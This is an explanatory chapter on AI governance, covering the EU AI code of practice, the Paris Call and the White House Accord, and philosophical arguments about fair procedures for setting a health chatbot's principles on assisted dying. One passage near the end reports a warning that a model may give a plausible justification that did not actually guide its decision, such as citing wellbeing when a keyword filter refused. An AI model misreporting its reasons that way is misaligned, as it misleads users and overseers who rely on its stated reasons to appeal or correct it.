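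The rest of the safety chapter suggests that companies did not control the whole process, because they would then have had little reason to accept outside testing of their models or to give a regulator unredacted documents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise finds that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. It also warns that industry involvement and the discretion left to providers could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

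Companies most likely won important concessions without controlling the outcome. The mandatory list now concentrates on catastrophes that many companies also say they fear, and the chairs relaxed the duty to test where companies had the weakest incentive to do so voluntarily. A company that helps someone build a weapon faces ruin, so it has its own reasons to test for that risk. It has less to lose from a modest bias that denies thousands of people a job interview, so outside pressure to test for that bias is more valuable.

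### Leaving or staying

Civil society groups disagreed about whether to remain in the process. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out. Others feared that the code would become even weaker without them. One representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers could use the groups' participation to "rubber stamp" the result, but that minimum protections might fall if the groups left.

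Both fears were reasonable. A group that stays can correct mistakes, learn what companies are asking for and alert journalists or members of parliament. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested to the Commission about the third draft. Leaving gives up these opportunities and sends only one public signal, which the organisers can ignore if enough similar groups remain.

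Leaving a rule-making process is more effective when groups do it together and name their conditions for returning. The Canadian organisations that rejected their government's AI consultation did this, though they did not get the extension they wanted. Participants in the European process found it hard to coordinate because they had no full list of one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

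Access Now, a digital rights group, gave up little influence when it resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, because the partnership had no power to impose rules on its members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice, and civil society organisations joined later. Access Now said that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it could promote that ban just as well from outside.

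MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied such bodies for a decade, found similar problems in other industries. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, on subjects such as palm oil and online privacy. It concluded that the initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people's rights or providing remedies for abuse. The people whose rights were at stake seldom sat on the governing bodies, and monitoring was often too weak to detect violations.

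The initiatives may have left people better off, despite the lack of evidence that they worked. Some may have helped bring about later laws. MSI Integrity itself considered them useful for learning and building trust, but not as substitutes for public regulation. The European code avoids part of this problem because a company that leaves it remains subject to the AI Act.

### The Paris Call and the White House Accord

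Two agreements from late 2026 have no comparable law behind them. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

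The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

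| | European code | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Nearly 1,000 participants in the drafting; companies sign | Six countries and ten companies signed | Companies signed with the US President |
| What binds the companies | The AI Act, whether or not they sign | Their public promise | Their public promise |
| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for the most advanced models | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Auditors whom the companies hire |
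| Deadlines | Set by the AI Act and the code | None | 31 December 2026 for safety teams and auditors |

The accord has firmer dates than the Paris Call, but its deadlines are in an awkward order. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, while the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. A company could therefore negotiate its auditor's contract before anyone has settled what the auditor should check. It could also replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

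Companies can also choose among these agreements. Meta joined the American commitments but not the European code or the Paris Call, while Google accepted the first two but not the Paris Call. A company that stays out of the Paris Call faces little more than some criticism, so its drafters had little leverage to demand a common limit on risk. The European drafters had more, because a company that refuses their code must still satisfy the AI Office.

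## Deciding fairly when disagreement remains

A company may sign a code because refusing would be worse for it, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to think the code is fair. People who lose an argument about AI need some other reason to accept the result, and many philosophers look for that reason in how people reach the decision.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in two countries to answer patients' health questions. One country, like Canada, allows doctors to help some seriously ill adults die under conditions set by law, while in the other, helping someone die is a crime. A woman with advanced cancer asks the chatbot whether she can get help to die and how she would apply.

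The company asks four people what the assistant should do. A patient who wants the choice demands full information. A Catholic doctor believes helping to end a life is always wrong and wants the assistant to take no part in it. A disability rights campaigner fears that ill people will feel like a burden if the assistant readily explains the procedure. A palliative care nurse, who treats pain and distress in seriously ill people, has met patients who asked to die and changed their minds once their pain was under control. Better evidence could show how often this happens, but the patient and the doctor would still disagree.

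### The argument for a fair process

The argument starts from the premise that informed, reasonable people disagree about values. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, call a moral view reasonable if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as individual rights and tolerance. They follow the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought modern societies would always contain such disagreement.

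The next premise is that one system cannot follow all these views. The assistant either explains how to apply or it doesn't, and if it stays silent, the doctor gets the outcome they want. This choice matters more because of AI's scale. When human doctors each decide for themselves, a patient whose doctor stays silent may later meet one who explains, but an assistant can respond to every patient in the same way. Schuster and Kilov describe a similar change on the roads. Human drivers sometimes protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians, but self-driving cars designed to do so would build that bias into the transport system.

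The third premise is that it is wrong to impose one group's values on others without a justification they could accept. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap". If the company could prove that assisted dying was right or wrong, the proof would justify its policy. Without proof, it needs another justification, which supporters of democratic methods hope to provide by giving everyone affected a say.

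The conclusion is that the assistant's principles should be chosen through a process everyone could accept. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel (2025), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, presents a version of this argument that he developed with Geoff Keeling of Google. They reject two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete. An assistant meant to be harmless, for example, must still decide whether explaining the procedure or withholding it would harm the woman more. They also think neither goal gives enough weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. On this account, an assistant could do exactly what its developer and its user want and still be misaligned, because nobody listened to the campaigner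 when its principles were chosen.

Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. By the common definition in *Fairness and artificial intelligence*, a procedure is unfair if it arbitrarily favours some people's claims over others'. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk summary, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A dying woman's claim to know her legal options is probably stronger than a stranger's wish that nobody should tell her, so a simple vote between them would be unfair. The talk also makes a case for adding randomness to automated decisions. A lottery can fairly allocate a kidney that two patients need equally. A lottery suits the assistant less well because information isn't scarce, and two women with the same question would get different answers for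 no good reason.

### Whose views count, and what counts as imposing them

The first premise covers only reasonable people, so someone has to decide who counts as reasonable. An insurer might want the assistant to suggest assisted dying to disabled patients because their care is expensive. Schuster and Kilov's definition excludes this view because it denies some people equal rights. The definition includes the Catholic doctor, as long as the doctor tolerates other people's beliefs.

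Critics can object that the definition assumes liberal values, which are in dispute. Steingrüber and Baum notice a related tension, since the third premise is that coercion is wrong, but the argument depends on moral uncertainty. They suggest that people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others. That is a good reply if the organiser excludes very few views and gives reasons each time. The insurer's staff can still attend and argue, but the others have no duty to design an assistant that satisfies them.

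Whether a policy imposes values on anyone also depends on what alternatives people have. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, the refusal coerces nobody, any more than a vegan supermarket does, but it would be coercive if people could buy food only through that assistant. Similarly, a patient loses little when the health assistant stays silent if they can ask a doctor or another chatbot, but much more if their hospital has closed its information desk or they are too ill to search. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same values.

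Competition helps the campaigner less, because the campaigner objects to what assistants tell other people. With more assistants on the market, a depressed patient may even find it easier to reach one that encourages death.

Experts might also justify a policy without a public process. Steingrüber and Baum discuss maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule defended by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. The experts give each moral view a probability, score every option according to each view, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose they give the patient's view a probability of 0.6 and the doctor's 0.4. Explaining the procedure scores +10 on the patient's view and −20 on the doctor's, while refusing to explain it scores −10 on the patient's view and 0 on the doctor's.

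Explain: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Refuse: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6

Explaining wins, but if it scored −40 on the doctor's view, its total would fall to −10 and refusing would win. The two views have no common unit for measuring wrongness, so the experts face the same difficulty as anyone who compares the strength of different people's preferences. The rule may help one person who is unsure what to think, but it gives the doctor little reason to defer, because someone who rejects the experts' conclusion can also reject their probabilities. Steingrüber and Baum leave the question open and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation.

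### Disagreement about the procedure

People disagree about procedures as well as values. The patient may want a vote among patients, the doctor a medical ethics committee, and the campaigner a panel with seats reserved for disabled people. If they need a fair procedure to choose between these, they will need another to choose that one, and so on. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Even choosing a free and equal vote means assuming that people ought to have equal influence, which someone might reasonably reject. They cannot settle the matter mathematically either, because by Arrow's theorem no method of combining rankings meets every plausible condition.

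The best reply is that each person needs only a good reason to accept the procedure they use, even if they do not all agree that it is the best one. Schuster and Kilov adopt this lower standard rather than asking for a process that nobody could reject. The doctor might prefer an ethics committee but accept a mixed panel that publishes its reasons and hears appeals. If people refused every procedure, the company would decide alone, which the doctor, the patient and the campaigner have even less reason to accept.

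This reply is easier to apply within one country, where most people already accept the parliament and courts, than across the company's two markets, which have no parliament in common.

Research on organisations suggests that people often accept procedures without solving the regress. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, knowing that a procedure is impartial can make people more willing to accept laws and policies that disadvantage them. But people can be willing to accept a decision without having good reason to, since a skilful organiser can make a biased panel look impartial.

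### Unjust results and missing people

A fair procedure can produce an unjust policy. A well-run panel might decide that the assistant should raise assisted dying more readily with patients who need constant care. Adding members would not necessarily help. Condorcet's jury theorem, which supporters of voting often cite, assumes that people judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 40%, perhaps because of a common prejudice against disabled people.

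Schuster and Kilov add that it is hard to tell which of these situations a panel is in. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show who is right, but no such test exists for a moral judgement.

Supporters of fair process can reply by limiting what any process may decide. In an earlier article on justice, Gabriel argued that some AI systems must be publicly justified and must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on using AI to allocate organs and other scarce medical resources, also argues for considering both the outcome and the process that led to it. Such limits bring back some of the original disagreement, because people dispute which outcomes are unjust, but a short list of limits still leaves most questions to the panel. Many democracies similarly let courts strike down laws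 passed by a fairly elected parliament.

People without a seat on the panel have not agreed to its process. Philosophers often argue that a process is still legitimate if everyone would have good reason to accept it, even if nobody asked them. But the company may imagine whatever agreement suits it. It can guard against this by publishing the panel's reasons, inviting objections from people who were absent, and reopening the question when someone raises a point the panel did not consider.

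Even universal participation might not make a decision legitimate. Schuster and Kilov compare two ways of deciding whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, voters know what they are voting for and how the votes will count. If people instead judge many individual cases and a model learns from their answers, nobody knows in advance what policy it will learn. Schuster and Kilov conclude that neither reinforcement learning from human feedback nor Constitutional AI makes a system's controversial decisions legitimate.

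Steingrüber and Baum think this confuses two problems. These methods put values into a system, and a company can use them with values that the public chose democratically. They are right about the methods, but voting on values does not settle how the system will behave. A panel could vote for "respect patients' autonomy" and later find that the assistant explains assisted dying to a depressed 19-year-old. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine their own application in particular cases. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that agreeing on a procedure does not remove other causes of misalignment. For instance, a technical fault could make the assistant break a rule that everyone accepted. The panel should therefore test and approve the assistant's answers as well as the wording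 of its principles.

### Shared principles, different reasons

Rawls's answer to lasting disagreement was an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same political principles for different moral or religious reasons. He distinguished this from a truce, which people keep only while neither side is strong enough to win.

The four people could probably agree that the assistant should never encourage anyone to die, should tell the truth about the law, and should make sure that patients know about palliative care. The doctor would support the first principle because life is sacred, the campaigner because ill people are easy to pressure, and the patient because a choice made under pressure is not free. These reasons don't depend on which side is winning, so the agreement should last even if public opinion changes. The World Economic Forum council's call for consensus is most realistic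 for principles like these.

The drawback is that the consensus does not answer the woman's question, because the four do not agree on whether the assistant should explain how to apply. Steingrüber and Baum warn that democratic agreement may yield only the "lowest common normative denominator", which is too little to regulate a system. If the company decides the question itself, it may again impose values on somebody, and it may be tempted to present its own choice as part of the consensus.

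### Shared rules without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that people often settle a particular case without agreeing on any general principle. He called the results incompletely theorised agreements. Rawls hoped people would agree on principles even if they differed about the deeper reasons for them, whereas Sunstein thought they could often leave the principles unsettled too.

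In the first country, the four might accept a narrow rule: if an adult asks directly how to apply, the assistant gives the health service's official page and offers contact with a palliative care team. The patient accepts it because it provides the information. The campaigner accepts it because the assistant gives no advice of its own, and the nurse because someone will check the woman's pain. The doctor may accept it as the least bad rule, since the official procedure includes checks that a search engine would not make. The doctor may also still refuse, because even a link is a form of help.

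In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) proposes that developers learn from how law combines rules and cases. A democratic authority makes general rules, and applying them over time gives them specific content. People can then converge on what a rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values. Caputo suggests using AI to create the cases. The panel could discuss cases in which a daughter asks on behalf of her father, a man asks the day after his diagnosis, and a teenager says the question is for a school essay.

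Agreements without reasons give little guidance on new cases. If the panel never said why it allowed the link, nobody can tell whether the assistant may also help the woman fill in the form, and whoever decides gains power. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators with judges and argues that current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. The company could reduce this risk by recording which cases its annotators found difficult and sending a sample of them back to the panel.

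Unexplained compromises are also hard to challenge. A patient who cannot use the official website, for example, has no stated principle to appeal to and can only ask for another compromise.

### Red lines and vetoes

The company could set red lines that forbid the assistant from recommending death to any user or describing a method of suicide. The safety of vulnerable people would then not depend on the panel weighing the risks correctly each time.

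The red line has to be worded narrowly, because a ban on "discussing ways to end life" might also stop the assistant from explaining that patients can refuse further chemotherapy, or from describing what happens when doctors sedate someone in the last days of an illness. Even a narrow red line doesn't settle the original question, because explaining a legal procedure is different from recommending it.

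With a veto, the civil society groups that walked out of the talks on the EU's code could have blocked the code. For a group that faces grave harm, such as disabled people who fear pressure to die, a veto offers protection that no number of panel seats can guarantee.

Vetoes favour whatever happens when nobody agrees. If the assistant stays silent by default, the doctor can win by vetoing every change, without persuading anyone. The patient has the same advantage if the assistant explains the procedure by default. The company therefore makes much of the decision when it sets the default.

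Giving several groups a veto can also halt a process. If seven groups each have an 80% chance of approving a proposal, and they decide independently, all seven will approve it only about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). An organiser can reduce this risk by giving a veto only to groups that would suffer serious harm, limiting it to the issue that threatens them, and letting it expire unless the group renews it with reasons.

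### Different answers in different countries

The company could agree on limits that apply everywhere and let the rest of its policy vary with the law in each country.

| What the user asks | Where assisted dying is legal | Where it is a crime |
|---|---|---|
| How would I apply? | Explain the conditions and give the official contact | Explain the law, palliative care and the right to refuse treatment |
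| Should I do it? | Make no recommendation and offer to find someone to talk to | The same |
| Could I travel abroad for it? | Explain that other countries have their own conditions | Explain the legal risk, including to relatives who help, and suggest a lawyer |
| I want to kill myself tonight | Offer immediate crisis support | The same |

Following each country's law respects that country's decision and fits Gabriel and Keeling's view that principles should vary with context. But the law is only a rough guide to what people value. Each country has a large minority that disagrees with its law, and some governments never asked their citizens. A government could also demand too much, for example by ordering the assistant to report everyone who asks about assisted dying. The limits that apply everywhere have to rule out such orders, and people will dispute those limits too.

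Users could make some choices within each country. A religious patient might ask the assistant never to mention assisted dying unless the patient raises it. This request is easy to allow because it affects almost nobody else. A setting that removed the offer of palliative care would be more dangerous, because the patients most likely to turn it on might be those in the greatest distress.

Even a policy of giving only facts involves choices. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes fairness from neutrality and points out that people can control a decision through the evidence they present and how they frame it. An assistant that describes the legal conditions in two paragraphs and palliative care in one line may influence the woman without saying anything false. The panel could compare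 the length, order and tone of answers in both countries.

### Provisional decisions with appeal and review

The company could also make a temporary rule, explain it and let people challenge it. Schuster and Kilov favour something similar. They observe that unelected officials, such as those in public health, make controversial decisions that most people have reason to accept. These officials work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to meet the same two conditions, and prefer indirect oversight partly because constant participation would burden citizens.

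For the health assistant, the company might adopt the rule about the official link for one year, publish its reasons and let an independent body hear complaints. The doctor would lose for now, but would know when the rule will be reviewed and what evidence might change the result. If the nurse is right that many patients change their minds once their pain is under control, the revised rule could require the assistant to offer a palliative care appointment before it gives the link.

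Review works badly when mistakes are irreversible or the people harmed cannot complain. An appeal that takes six months does not help a woman with three months to live, and a patient who felt pressure to die cannot report it after dying. The company would need a human who can answer urgent appeals within a day, and should let families and patient groups complain on others' behalf. Reviewers could also read a random sample of conversations, although this would expose some very private ones.

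Appeals also depend on people being told the real reasons for a decision. Schuster and Kilov warn that a model may learn to produce a plausible justification that did not guide its decision. If the assistant refuses to answer because of a crude keyword filter but tells the woman that it was protecting her wellbeing, she will contest its judgment about her wellbeing rather than the filter.

### Matching decision rights to risk

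These methods differ in how much power they give the people affected. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes matching that power to the level of risk.

| Risk | Role of the people affected |
|---|---|
| Low | They can comment in writing or at hearings |
| Medium | They deliberate in citizen panels and workshops |
| High | They share binding decisions, with vetoes and appeals |

Grading decision rights is sensible in principle because it saves the most demanding forms of participation for the decisions that matter most. Few people would want a citizens' panel on the assistant's opening greeting, but a comment period seems too little for its answers to questions about death.

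The difficulty is that people dispute the level of risk. Sahoo and Chhawacharia measure it with an Incident Severity Score, which in its simplest form is

score = a × impact + b × exploitability + c × replicability + d × exposure

Exploitability is how easily someone could misuse the system, replicability is how easily the harm could spread, and exposure is how many people face it. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b, c and d add up to 1. Sahoo and Chhawacharia designed the score for threats to democracy, such as election manipulation, but the health assistant would raise the same problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the assistant scores 0.9 for impact, 0.3 for exploitability, 0.8 for replicability and 0.2 for exposure. The exposure score is low because few patients ask about assisted dying.

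| Who sets the weights | Impact | Exploitability | Replicability | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Nobody: all equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| The campaigner | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

If the score is above 0.6, a safety committee may demand an impact assessment with consultation, or changes to the design. The score passes 0.6 with the campaigner's weights but not with the company's, although the two agree on all four factors. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also offer a second formula for risks that amplify one another, which raises the score with equal weights from 0.55 to 0.67, past the threshold. People who disagree about the assistant therefore end up arguing about weights and formulas, which fewer people can follow.

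Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that such a score is political, but argue that stating the weights openly lets people contest them. That is an advantage over a score with hidden weights. When stakeholders choose weights that differ too much, they must explain their reasons and see how different weights would change the result. If they still cannot agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails.

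This rule works when only one side faces serious harm. In the assisted-dying case, the woman with cancer and the disabled people who fear pressure are both directly affected. She thinks silence is the greater danger, because she might die in pain without knowing that she had a legal alternative, and they think the explanation is. Both assessments are protective, but they support opposite decisions. The rule also rewards exaggeration and gives great power to whoever decides which communities are affected and who speaks for them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate representatives, and they list conflicts over basic values as an open problem.

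Their veto is also weaker than it first appears. In the detailed version, affected communities can petition for an independent review, after which the committee must reconsider and the company must show that it has reduced the risk. This should not be called a veto, since the committee can still reject the objection. But it might suit the health assistant better than a true veto, because it puts the burden of proof on the company without letting one group block the policy indefinitely. The proposal is untested, though Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to apply the score to past failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in elections.

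Regulators could avoid part of the dispute by assigning decision rights according to facts that are easier to check than a risk score. They could ask whether the system advises on irreversible decisions, whether users have another source of help, and whether a public service requires people to use it. People would argue about this list too, but they could do so before they knew which products it would cover, when they would have less reason to shape it to suit themselves. Advising on irreversible decisions would be enough to qualify the health assistant for the strongest form of participation.

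Even then, high risk would not by itself justify a veto. If the campaigner can stop the assistant from explaining the law, the woman with cancer is harmed. If she can veto restrictions, patients vulnerable to pressure may be harmed instead. When both speaking and staying silent could cause grave harm, both groups need a share in the decision, and neither should be able to make it alone.
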